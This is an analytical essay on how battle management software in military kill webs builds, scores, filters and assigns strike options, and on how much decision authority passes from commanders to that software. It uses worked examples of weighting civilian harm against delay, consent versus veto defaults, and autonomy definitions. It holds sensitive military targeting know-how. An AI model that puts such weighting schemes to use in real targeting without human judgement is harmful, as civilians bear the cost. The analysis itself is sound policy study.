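# Human Authority over Software that Composes and Allocates Fires in Kill Webs

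## What is a kill web, and what does battle management software do in one?

A kill web is a military network in which sensors, communication links and weapons can work together in many combinations, so a commander can attack a target with whichever are available and within reach. The term grew out of the older term "kill chain," which refers to the steps of a single attack. Software now helps choose the combinations, which raises the question of how much of the decision to use force stays with the people in command.

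### The six steps of a kill chain

US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives "kill chain" as the colloquial name for this sequence. The first four terms go back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

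The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for operations involving more than one service, gives the inputs and outputs of each step. In the find step for a mobile missile launcher, for example, a sensor picks up something that may be a launcher, and the staff nominate it as a potential target. In the fix step, they point more sensors at it until they have a positive identification, a location accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the launcher will stay exposed. They then track it, and if the sensors lose it, they return to the fix step or the find step.

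The target step has the most tasks. The staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force) and the list of things forces may not strike. They estimate collateral damage, select a weapon, make sure the attack will not endanger friendly forces, and obtain approval. In the engage step, the chosen unit receives the order and attacks. The assess step is a first estimate of the damage, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second strike.

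Formal approval therefore happens in the fourth step, which the U.S. Air Force warns can be the longest because it has so many requirements. The earlier steps mostly take up sensors and analysts' time, but they still shape the decision because a commander can only approve an attack on something that a person or a machine has already found and identified.

### From chain to web

One machine can sometimes carry out the whole chain. An armed drone, for example, may detect a target, attack it and film the result. The F-35 fighter also combines sensing, processing and attack in one expensive aircraft. A kill web, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mosaic Warfare's 'Kill Web'* describes it, spreads those functions over many crewed and uncrewed aircraft that share data across a changing network. Nobody has to decide in advance which sensor will serve which weapon. The chain forms when a target appears,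 and its parts may be reassigned afterwards.

A kill web is attractive because it offers many possible chains from sensor to weapon. Four sensors, three links and five weapons that all work with one another yield 60 chains, and doubling each figure yields 480. If an enemy destroys one of the four original sensors, 45 chains remain, whereas a fixed chain that loses its only sensor stops working. Range, timing and incompatible radios rule out many of these combinations in practice, but adding compatible nodes still adds options. *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023), from the Mitchell Institute, an air-power research institute, likewise argues that more compatible nodes mean more possible paths, which helps a force survive losses and makes it harder to predict.

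Crews were assembling kill chains across several aircraft long before the term "kill web" caught on. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, describes an RC-135 surveillance aircraft picking up a radio emission from a threat on the ground. Its crew try to locate the signal while arranging for a second sensor to confirm it, perhaps the ground-scanning radar of an E-8 or a drone's camera. No single crew has all the information. By 2016, Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, was using "kill webs" to describe how he wanted maritime and joint forces to fight (Breaking Defense, 2016).

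Britain calls its version of a kill web the Digital Targeting Web. It is meant to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons and other means of acting on a target), terms used in *Building the Digital Targeting Web* by Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory. A defence official told Janes in June 2025 that the principle was to link any sensor, in space, in the air, on the surface or below it, to a full range of effectors.

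Real kill webs join some sensors to some weapons. Joining any sensor to any weapon is still an aim, because the hardware and organisation are well behind the principle. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a broad framework with no single system behind it. Most of the necessary technology already exists, but in separate parts of the armed forces. The British government promised a minimum version by the end of 2026 and full capability a year later. The United States has a similar problem. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises each American service for building its own version of the same network.

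### Battle management by hand

Someone must choose among the possible chains during the fight, and that work is called battle management. *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, an essay by Coleman, an Air Force colonel who led a command-and-control wing, uses the definition from joint doctrine, in which battle managers determine "where, when, and with which force to apply capabilities against specific threats." In a typical case, an officer must decide where to send the next pair of fighters when several sectors need help at once.

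Without automation, a strike on the missile launcher requires a staff. The commander has usually made much of the decision before anyone sees the launcher, by ranking objectives, naming the kinds of target that warrant an immediate response, setting how much risk to accept and delegating some approvals. Intelligence analysts direct the sensors and judge what the object is and why it matters to the enemy. Operations officers track which aircraft, batteries and munitions are free, match one to the target and coordinate the attack with everything else friendly forces are doing. A legal adviser (a judge advocate in US forces) explains how the law of war and the rules of engagement apply.

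The weapons crew carries out the attack. For targets already in the day's plan, the U.S. Air Force normally gives the weapon's operator engagement authority, though the operator must still follow the rules of engagement. For a launcher that appears unexpectedly, the operations staff must get approval first.

Even a small strike takes several people. According to CSIS, a first-person-view drone (a small craft that a pilot flies through its camera) requires a team of three to six in Ukraine: the pilot, an operator who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

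### Why armed forces want software for it

The plainest reason to use battle management software is the number of weapons involved. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, by CSIS's figures, and no staff could match them to targets and keep them out of one another's way by telephone. A force with fewer weapons faces a different difficulty when it tries to borrow from other services. *ACK*, a description of the Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs programme from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency, explains why. Mission commanders have little or no insight into what other parts of the force have available. Each part has its own missions, so it is hard to say how lending a ship or a satellite would affect them. If several options do turn up, the commander needs a way to compare them quickly.

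Planning can also be too slow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the standard American cycle for planning a day's air sorties at 72 hours, but a launcher that fires and drives off may leave only minutes to respond. According to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyber, electronic and long-range attacks, which makes a large central headquarters vulnerable as well as slow. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, Army leaders describe their goal as human decisions at machine speed.

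Much of the case for this software comes from people who build it or urge governments to buy it. The argument from numbers still looks sound, because the number of possible kill chains grows much faster than any staff. The argument from speed is weaker, because staffs can save time in other ways. The U.S. Air Force, for example, recommends working on several steps at once and settling priorities and guidance before any target appears.

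### Orchestration software

Orchestration software assembles kill chains, pairs targets with weapons and puts the tasks in order. It typically produces an engagement plan, which is a proposal to strike a given target at a given time using a given weapon and sensor. Several plans together form a course of action. The software is a decision aid when a person decides what to do with the proposal.

DARPA's ACK software, for example, treats the force as a marketplace, using algorithms adapted from online commerce. A commander who needs an effect on a target is the buyer, and units with sensors, weapons or supporting equipment are sellers that offer what they can spare. The software helps the commander select a combination and can substitute another seller if one drops out. The Air Force used ACK in a September 2020 demonstration that involved attacks with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries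 (DARPA, *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time*, 2020).

The design lets suppliers offer an effect without disclosing how they will produce it, which protects secret capabilities. It also means that a commander may choose an option while knowing less about how it works than a staff officer who had arranged it personally would.

Other systems are in service or close to it. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System lets a user select a target that an AI model has detected in video and compare nearby strike assets (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Ukraine's Delta gives the country's forces a common layer for their many kinds of drone. Agent Network, an American project announced in 2026, develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for work that CDAO, the Pentagon's chief AI office, describes as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".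 The project aims to produce new target options within seconds. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reported continuing concerns about how the Pentagon will govern such agents.

Orchestration software works out which machine should go after which target and when. This is different from on-board autonomy, which is what a single drone or missile can do by itself after launch, such as plan a route, navigate without GPS, recognise a target or choose how to hit it. Either can exist without the other. A pilot may steer a drone by hand for its whole flight towards a target that software selected, and a crew may launch a missile that homes in by itself as part of an attack that officers planned entirely with a map and a radio.

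The two levels have also developed at different rates. CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone with complete on-board autonomy, though the same paper also says Russia has fielded "fully autonomous systems", so complete autonomy is evidently hard to define. Orchestration software is already in daily use in Ukraine, where people still fly most of the drones it coordinates.

### In, on and out of the loop

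Discussions of human oversight usually sort systems by where a person stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle that ends in an engagement. With a person in the loop, each engagement needs that person's approval. With a person on the loop, the engagement goes ahead unless the person stops it. With people out of the loop, they neither approve engagements nor stop them. If the person is busy, distracted or cut off, a system that needs approval will not fire, but one that only allows a veto will.

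Some of the officers who develop battle management software use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs an Air Force team working on the subject, describes a human in the loop as someone who helps form the decision. When the human is on the loop, he says, the computer does the triage, prioritising and sequencing and makes all the recommendations, and the person will "just make some final decisions". A commander in that position still approves the strike, and so counts as in the loop under the usual definition. An assurance that a person remains in the loop can therefore mean either that an officer worked through the options or that an officer only approved what the computer recommended.

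A kill web also involves too many decisions to be described as a single loop. Ohlund's team has mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control, and tests software on groups of them in a series of experiments called DASH. A person may be in the loop when a weapon is fired but not when software ranks the targets or discards a slower but safer weapon. In *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*, Brown describes the Air Force's plan to give machines routine and data-heavy tasks and leave people the decisions that call for moral judgement. The principle is sensible, but many data-heavy tasks also call for moral judgement. Matching a weapon to a target, for example, helps determine how many bystanders are at risk.

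### Authority, control and responsibility

Authority is the right to decide, control is the ability to change the outcome, and responsibility is being answerable for that outcome. People often don't distinguish the three in ordinary speech because they tend to picture a commander who gives an order, can withdraw it and takes the blame if it was wrong.

Armed forces have never kept the authority to command and the work of directing forces wholly together. Military doctrine uses "control" in a narrow sense, to mean directing forces, and Coleman points out that the people who do this often act on a commander's authority without holding any themselves. But a battle manager is an officer or enlisted specialist whom the commander can question, overrule or discipline. Software can take over the directing, which leaves the commander without a person to question about it.

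Suppose a program offers a brigade commander one plan for hitting the launcher, 20 seconds before the launcher reaches a tunnel. The commander has full authority to refuse and will answer for the strike, but has no time to look for a better plan and so has little control beyond approving or rejecting this one. Months earlier, an engineer set how heavily the program weighs speed against collateral damage. That choice influenced the result, but the engineer has no authority over the strike and may not know it took place. The battery crew can still decline to fire, but they may know only the target's coordinates.

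Recent American policy treats accountability and controllability as separate requirements. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, places accountability at every level of command. According to CSIS, it also requires that AI systems be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system brings about and take corrective action. An armed force could meet the first requirement on paper by naming an officer responsible for each strike and still fail the second.

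## Which decisions move from the commander to the software?

Orchestration software usually leaves the final decision to strike with a person, but smaller, earlier decisions do move, such as what counts as a target, how much a minute's delay matters and which options a busy commander sees. The software makes some of these during the fight in place of a staff officer. The people who write its rules and set its weights make the others before the fight starts.

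In a hypothetical example, a brigade wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher. Its network includes 12 sensors, 4 communication relays and 15 weapons. A chain needs one of each, so there are 12 × 4 × 15 = 720 possible chains for this target, and the commander sees three of them.

### Nominating the target

When people make this decision, an analyst judges what an object is and makes the case for attacking it. The Air Force calls the decision "perceive actionable entity", one of 52 in its 2022 map of command and control, the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the decision determines whether an object of interest should become a target. Briefing slides accompanying the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) describe software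 that would link objects to the commander's objectives and calculate when forces could act on them.

Software that nominates targets unaided replaces the analyst's judgement. An analyst who reviews the software's list keeps only part of that judgement, because they can strike out a mislabelled tractor but will rarely notice that a launcher is missing.

The commander has to exercise judgement earlier. A staff can be told to "be careful around the hospital" and ask what that means when a case comes up, but software needs a distance in metres, which somebody must choose beforehand. DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* notes that the Air Force's list also includes "parse orders and plans", so software may eventually do part of this translation.

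### Building chains and removing the unsuitable ones

A staff works largely from memory and practice, so it might consider five or six mostly familiar chains for the launcher, whereas software can list all 720. Leaving this listing to software takes little judgement away from people and may give them more options. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Washington think tank CSBA, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) expect some machine-made plans to be ones that a human staff would not normally consider. The list depends on which units the software treats as available. A commander who wants to hold back two of the 15 weapons for a later attack has to say so first, which cuts the number of chains to 624.

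The software then removes chains that break a constraint. Suppose 600 of the 720 fail because the weapon can't reach the launcher or the radios don't work together, and another 70 break a rule about protected sites or permitted weapons, leaving 50. Physical limits seldom call for judgement, but rules often do. A staff officer who sees that a chain breaks a rule can ask headquarters for an exception or suggest waiting until a bus has passed. If the software simply deletes the chain, the officer has no occasion to do so.

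A hard limit can settle the choice between two of the chains before any scoring starts. Option A, a missile, has a 0.9 probability of hitting, takes 4 minutes and has an expected harm (average civilian casualties) of 3. Option B, a smaller bomb from a more distant aircraft, has a 0.8 probability of hitting, takes 11 minutes and has an expected harm of 0.5. A cap of 2 on expected harm would delete A. A 10-minute deadline would delete B, even if the deadline were only an analyst's guess at how long the launcher would stay put. In either case, the commander might never learn that the deleted option existed.

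### Scoring and ranking

To rank options that differ in several ways, software needs some means of comparing unlike things. If both options survive the limits, the software in this example gives each a single score:

score = hit probability − a × minutes − b × expected civilian harm

Here a = 0.02, so a one-minute delay counts as much as a drop of two percentage points in hit probability. The weight b determines how much civilian harm counts.

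| | Hit probability | Minutes | Expected civilian harm | Score at b = 0.05 | Score at b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Option B | 0.8 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.505 |

A ranks first at b = 0.05 and B ranks first at b = 0.15. The order flips at b = 0.096, where 0.82 − 3b equals 0.58 − 0.5b. The launcher, the weapons and the people nearby are the same in both columns, so whoever sets b largely makes the choice between A and B.

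The weights look less technical when expressed as exchange rates between expected casualties and delay. One expected casualty counts as much as 2.5 minutes of delay at b = 0.05 and 7.5 minutes at b = 0.15.

The weight on time can matter just as much. An engineer worried about launchers escaping might double a to 0.04 without thinking about civilians, and A would then lead by 0.29 to 0.285 even at b = 0.15. The estimates matter too. With a back at 0.02 and b at 0.15, lowering the estimate of A's expected harm from 3 to 2 puts A ahead of B.

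A parameter such as b is therefore a delegated command decision, whether or not anyone thought of it that way. Staff officers weigh the same things case by case. Within the limits of the law of attack, many would accept more risk to bystanders to stop a launcher about to fire on a city than to destroy an empty one, but a fixed b treats both cases the same. A commander who sets b for each task keeps much more of the judgement than one who inherits a default.

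The commander should at least know what goes into the score, which "0.67" and "0.555" alone do not show. *Functional Categories of Support to Operations in Military Information Systems* (2010) requires that the decision maker know the relevant criteria, although decision-support software need not impose any particular method of choosing.

Software can also compare options without reducing them to one number. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (May 2025), as reproduced on the procurement site BidNet Direct, covers a decision named "match effectors", the pairing of weapons with a desired effect. It calls for a "partially ordered set" of matches and for software that exposes the uncertainties and conflicts in them. In a partial order, some pairs of options have no ranking. A is faster and more likely to hit, while B is safer for civilians,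 so a partial order could leave them unranked for the commander to choose between. This leaves more of the decision to people than the formula does, but many of the 50 chains could also end up unranked.

### Choosing how many to show

Three options may be enough for a commander with minutes to decide, but cutting 50 chains to three requires a judgement about what the commander would want to compare. Suppose option A's sensor and missile can work through any of the four relays, which makes four chains with almost the same score. At b = 0.05 all four outrank B, so a list of the three highest-scoring chains would show the commander the same strike three times and leave out B, the safer option.

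A good operations officer wouldn't present options that are nearly the same. A designer can add a rule that forces the software's options to vary, but must then decide what counts as different. The options could differ in weapon, arrival time or risk to civilians, and each rule would give the commander a different set to choose from.

In its request for tools for another decision, "generate battle courses of action", the Air Force expects more courses of action than people can make sense of manually. In the text on BidNet Direct, it suggests presenting them as a hypergraph, a network diagram in which one link can join several items. Commanders would see far more than three options, but they would need time to read the diagram.

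### Reassigning weapons when conditions change

Suppose the commander approves B, and four minutes later the aircraft has to turn back. The software finds a replacement with a heavier bomb, which raises the expected harm from 0.5 to 1.5. Rules written beforehand determine whether the commander's approval covers this new strike. A loose rule allows any weapon that can destroy the launcher, so the software's choice replaces a new judgement by the commander. A tight rule might allow only substitutes with no higher expected harm. It would send this case back to the commander, which would use up some of the time that automatic reassignment is meant to save.

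Automated reassignment also settles disputes between units. If the software takes the replacement aircraft from an attack that a neighbouring battalion was preparing, it has ranked the battalion's target below the launcher. Two officers might have argued over the aircraft or taken the dispute to their common superior. The software instead applies priorities that someone entered earlier, and the battalion may find out only when its aircraft leaves.

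### Checking the steps against the Air Force's model

The Transformational Model is a useful check on this sequence because it starts from the choices people make rather than from what any particular program does. It divides the 52 decisions among battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management, the last of which has 13. Nomination corresponds to "perceive actionable entity", while generating, removing, scoring and ranking fit within "match effectors".

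"Generate battle courses of action" adds a step that the example left out. Once the software has matched a weapon to a target, it works out what else the attack needs to succeed and where every participant will be afterwards. Option B might need a tanker to refuel the aircraft and a second aircraft to jam a radar on its route. A commander who chooses B after comparing it with A on three numbers also approves those supporting moves, some of which put more crews in danger.

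The list also includes decisions that affect the options well before any target appears. AFRL's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) seeks tools for "posture and sustain assets". Where aircraft wait and how much fuel they carry determine which of the 720 chains are possible an hour later.

The descriptions of the matching and planning tools on BidNet Direct do not specify who sets the measures for comparing options. This gap is significant because Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, told Brown that developers can use it to find places where machines can take on "decision-making roles". Henley (2026) reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the Air Force also began combining tools from its first three experiments with the model in 2026. When one tool's output becomes the next tool's input, a doubtful nomination can appear to be an established fact by the time it reaches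 the matching step.

### Human command and machine control

Clark and colleagues propose a division of labour they call "human command and machine control" for mosaic warfare, DARPA's concept of fighting with many simple units in a kill web. DARPA sponsored the study, and co-author Patt had been deputy director of the agency's Strategic Technologies Office, so the study is partly a case for an idea its sponsor already favoured.

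Under this division, the commander decides the overall approach, enters the tasks and an estimate of the enemy's strength, and chooses which units to make available. The units then bid for tasks based on their position, speed and condition, much as in DARPA's ACK software. The control system simulates combinations and proposes one or more courses of action. A commander who dislikes the proposals changes the task orders and runs the system again. Human staffs would send out the resulting orders at first, and the control system might do so later.

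This leaves people with much more to decide than whether to approve a plan. Choosing the tasks is arguably the most important decision in an operation, and Clark and colleagues leave it to people. They treat a system that chose its own tasks, wrote its own orders and approved its own plan as a different kind of machine. This division is harder to maintain once software also nominates targets, because proposing a target comes close to proposing a task.

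The control system would also affect who commands which parts of the force. Enemy jamming may cut a commander off from some units, so the system would group units that can communicate with each other into cells, each with its own commander. Very junior officers could then run complicated attacks with hardly any staff, and so with few people to question the plan.

### What the wargames found about trust

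CSBA tried the concept in three wargames set in about 2035. Some teams planned with a simple stand-in for the control system, which offered three courses of action each turn, while another team planned in the usual way. Players using the stand-in quickly accepted most of its plans and were willing to consider unfamiliar combinations of forces. They thought of the plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them.

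This surprised the organisers. In OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019), the same three researchers recall making plans in case the players revolted against the system. Instead, some players credited it with features it didn't have.

When choosing among the three options, teams also focused on a single score, much like the one in the launcher example. This "figure of merit" combined a force's estimated effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the commander's criteria. Clark and colleagues caution that it was not a true measure of capability. The inputs they describe include task priority, timing, risk tolerance and the mix of crewed and uncrewed units, but there is no separate input for civilian harm.

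The quick acceptance is weaker evidence of trust than it first appears. Players who rejected all three plans could not write their own, a restriction that helped stop them from falling back on habit. They had to revise their orders and run the system again. The organisers also penalised slow choices, sometimes by cutting a unit's effectiveness by 40 per cent, and in a few cases a stronger force lost the battle because of the penalty. Clark and colleagues attribute much of the unquestioning acceptance to the game's extreme simplicity.

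Some players did ask sensible questions, such as how an unusual group of units would communicate and what each unit contributed, but the stand-in could not answer in detail. Players could change its settings and watch the plans change, which Clark and colleagues believe reinforced trust. That is a reasonable way to learn how a system responds, but it doesn't show that the plans would work. The enemy followed a script, and the organisers judged the results with a model built on the same basic ideas as the control system.

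Serving officers may also be harder to persuade than wargame players. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents.

### Staffs have always filtered options

No commander has ever reviewed 720 chains. An operations officer who brings three options has already excluded the rest, often without knowing most existed. The officer has also weighed speed against civilian harm by training and instinct. Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia, who led the team behind the Air Force's model, described the present human process to DefenseScoop as "a black box". Zall hopes a wide set of machine-made options will counterbalance human biases.

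On this view, written weights are an improvement. A lawyer can look at b = 0.05 and ask why a casualty counts for only two and a half minutes. Nobody can inspect an operations officer's private weighting in the same way, and it may change with fatigue or after a bad week. An armed force can also rerun last year's cases with a different b and see which recommendations change. These are strong reasons to write the weights down, provided that commanders can see the weights and that the weights account for most of the result.

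The officer who has to choose between A and B often cannot inspect b, although an engineer with enough time may be able to. The hit probability of 0.9 and the expected harm of 3 may come from other models. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot easily trace a machine-learning model's predictions back to its input data, so they want the control system to explain its plans. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) compares such a model with a human colleague, whom anyone can ask to show the analysis behind a decision. Zall, by contrast, told DefenseScoop that the software services would work "behind the glass", mostly out of the battle manager's sight.

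A badly chosen b also affects every brigade that runs the software, at once and in the same direction. An operations officer who undervalues civilian harm affects only one brigade, and the officer in the next may err in the opposite direction. Corrections to the software spread as widely as its errors. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes a case in which one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, which means that one flaw caused at least two thirds of the invalid ones.

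The number of options makes such a flaw hard to spot by eye. Two companies in that experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An operations officer who drops four options can usually remember what they were and why they were dropped. When software drops hundreds, a commander can find out what happened to the slower, safer one only if the software records what it removed and at which step.

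## Where does a decision aid end and an autonomous function begin?

Most definitions of autonomy depend on whether a person gives the final order, even when software has shaped most of the attack. US policy calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. But an operator may spend ten minutes comparing plans, press a button with seconds to spare, or give permission hours before a target appears. Five tests can help tell these cases apart, though they often give conflicting results.

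### Four ways to attack the wrong lorry

Suppose the software in the launcher example makes a mistake, and the "launcher" is a lorry carrying a crane. An officer who compared the latest sensor image with an older one would notice the error in about a minute. The brigade could have set up the software in any of four ways:

- Ranked list: the software shows three plans with scores and arrival times, but no image. The officer has two minutes to order one of them or none.
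- Consent: the software shows one plan and the images. Nothing happens unless the officer approves within 20 seconds.
- Veto: the software shows one plan and the images. The attack goes ahead in five minutes unless the officer stops it.
- Standing permission: at dawn, the commander authorised attacks on any launcher in a ten-kilometre square until noon. The software attacks without showing anyone the target.

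| Test | Ranked list | Consent | Veto | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal: did a person approve? | Yes | Yes | Only if silence counts | Only the class of target |
| Default: what happens if nobody acts? | No attack | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| Informational: could the person have known the plan was wrong? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Temporal: was there time to check? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
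| Counterfactual: would the person ever have chosen otherwise? | On the weapon, but hardly on the target | Rarely | Probably | Not for a single target |

Only the veto arrangement gives the officer both the images and the time to save the lorry, although the formal and default tests favour the ranked list and consent. The example is contrived, since a shortage of time is often why armed forces want a veto arrangement, but it shows that a person's formal role is a poor guide to what they can do.

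The formal test is the easiest to apply because a log can record every approval, but it doesn't distinguish a 20-second approval from a ten-minute one. The default test is almost as easy, and an engineer can apply it before anyone uses the system.

The informational test depends heavily on what the screen shows. All three plans on the ranked list here rest on the same mistaken identification, so the officer can't correct it by choosing among them, even though a ranked list seems to leave the most to the officer. The temporal test depends on workload as well as the countdown. If six five-minute countdowns start together and each check takes a minute, one officer can finish only five checks in time.

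The answers in the counterfactual row are guesses based on the set-up, because a real answer requires a record of many decisions. Even with that record, an officer who approves 200 plans out of 200 may be passive, or the software may have been right every time. The test also has to be about a specific choice, because an officer who often prefers the second plan on the list is exercising judgement about weapons but may never question a target.

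A system can therefore pass the formal test but fail the others. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn that decision aids can become de facto autonomous weapon systems when operators passively approve their recommendations.

### What difference does the default make?

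A simple calculation shows when it matters whether a system requires consent or only allows a veto. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are bad. The officer reviews 80 per cent of all plans in time, recognises half of the bad ones among those reviewed, and never rejects a good one.

Suppose there are 50 bad plans, and the officer reviews 40 of them, rejecting 20 and letting 20 through. Under consent, the 10 plans the officer never reached lapse because nobody approved them, so there are 20 bad attacks. Under veto, those 10 also go ahead, which makes 30.

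In general, let e be the share of plans that are bad, r the share that the officer reaches in time, and d the share of bad plans that the officer recognises on looking. The share of all plans that become bad attacks is:

consent: e × r × (1 − d)

veto: e × (1 − r × d)

The difference is e × (1 − r), so the default matters only when the officer can't review every plan. Standing permission is the same as a veto system with r = 0, where the officer reviews no plans and all 50 bad attacks go ahead.

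Requiring consent also means losing some good plans. In the example, 190 of the 950 good plans lapse because the officer didn't reach them in time. That may be tolerable if the target is a launcher that will probably reappear tomorrow, but not if the plan is to intercept a missile heading for a city. Consent also gives little protection when the officer cannot recognise errors (d = 0). It still allows 40 bad attacks, compared with 50 under veto, and it prevents the other 10 only because the officer was too late to approve them.

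### Standing permission for a class of targets

Under standing permission, some approval exists, so the result of the formal test depends on how specific the approval must be. On the "wider loop" view, associated with the Netherlands, commanders exercise human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise this view as too permissive. They also argue that any single formula for human control tends to be too loose or too strict, because it must cover every weapon and every use.

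The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles an area looking for radars, works on this kind of permission. People choose the area and load a library of hostile radar signals, but they don't pick the particular radar the Harpy hits. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the Harpy compares the signals it detects with the library and attacks a match without further confirmation.

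A permission that starts out specific and becomes general is harder to classify. US policy lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

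At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could travel 10 kilometres in those 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, possibly among other tanks that nobody selected. In practice, permission to attack the selected tanks has become permission to attack any tanks in the area, although the order and the software are unchanged.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers faced a similar problem of classification long before kill webs. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. In its later and better-known form, the scale runs roughly as follows:

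1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

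The ranked list is at level 3, consent at level 5 and veto at level 6. Standing permission is at level 7 or above, depending on what the software reports afterwards. The step from level 4 to level 5 is easy to overlook. An officer who agrees with the suggestion at level 4 still has to arrange the attack, perhaps by calling the battery, whereas approving it at level 5 starts the attack.

The scale clearly separates consent from veto, but it does not distinguish between having five minutes to veto and having five seconds. It also gives one number to a system that does several jobs. Software that found the target itself and software that received it from an analyst would both be at level 5 if an officer had to approve the attack. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

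### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this second weakness by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one.

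In a kill chain, the first two stages roughly cover finding, fixing and tracking, the third covers most of the target step, and the fourth is the engagement. If software directs the sensors, identifies the launcher and matches a missile to it, the first three stages are highly automated even if a crew loads, aims and fires by hand.

This pattern is decades old. SAGE, the American air defence system of the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars into tracks of approaching aircraft. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the system highlighted the defences within range, and operators then ordered the engagement. SAGE therefore automated much of the information work and some of the selection. Today's orchestration software automates much more of the third stage.

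Two people can disagree about whether a system is autonomous because one is judging it by the third stage of the four-stage model and the other by the fourth. Parasuraman and colleagues designed the model to help engineers decide what to automate, so it doesn't settle which stage should count in law or policy. Their main criterion is the effect on human performance, and their secondary criteria include reliability and how much harm a bad outcome would do. By those criteria, automating the choice of a target calls for more caution than automating a fuel report, even at the same level of automation.

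### Does human approval keep the whole system semi-autonomous?

The most common position is that a human decision separates a decision aid from an autonomous weapon. Sari, a professor of international law, argues that a decision aid produces assessments, predictions and recommendations, and that at least one human decision comes between these and any physical effect, whereas an autonomous weapon system applies force itself. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, likewise notes that decision aids may not qualify as autonomous weapons because people are still in charge.

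This position reflects a real difference in how harm comes about. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a crane lorry as a launcher will attack unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision aid does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The argument is strong when the person can check the identification, but much weaker when approval takes 20 seconds and checking takes a minute.

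The word "select" is also difficult to apply because, as Sari shows, target selection in NATO doctrine is a gradual narrowing. Political leaders decide which kinds of target may be attacked, staffs develop and validate candidates, commanders approve some of them, and crews confirm each one's identity before firing. In principle, a machine could take over any of these activities, but even for the Harpy, people have done the early narrowing. Sari therefore argues that selection is never fully automatic and that a definition should focus on how the operator and system divide the work.

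The same reasoning applies to systems that need human approval. If the commander's early choices are part of selecting the Harpy's target, then software that cuts a long list of candidates to one has also done part of the selecting. The officer who approves the crane lorry has selected it mainly by not refusing it.

### Should the definition cover the software?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. They note that the American definition depends on what the operator does, not on what the system is made of. Once orchestration software assigns targets and times strikes without an operator's intervention, it selects and engages targets as the definition uses those terms. If policy covers only the drone, they argue, the software that made the decision will not undergo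 the required checks.

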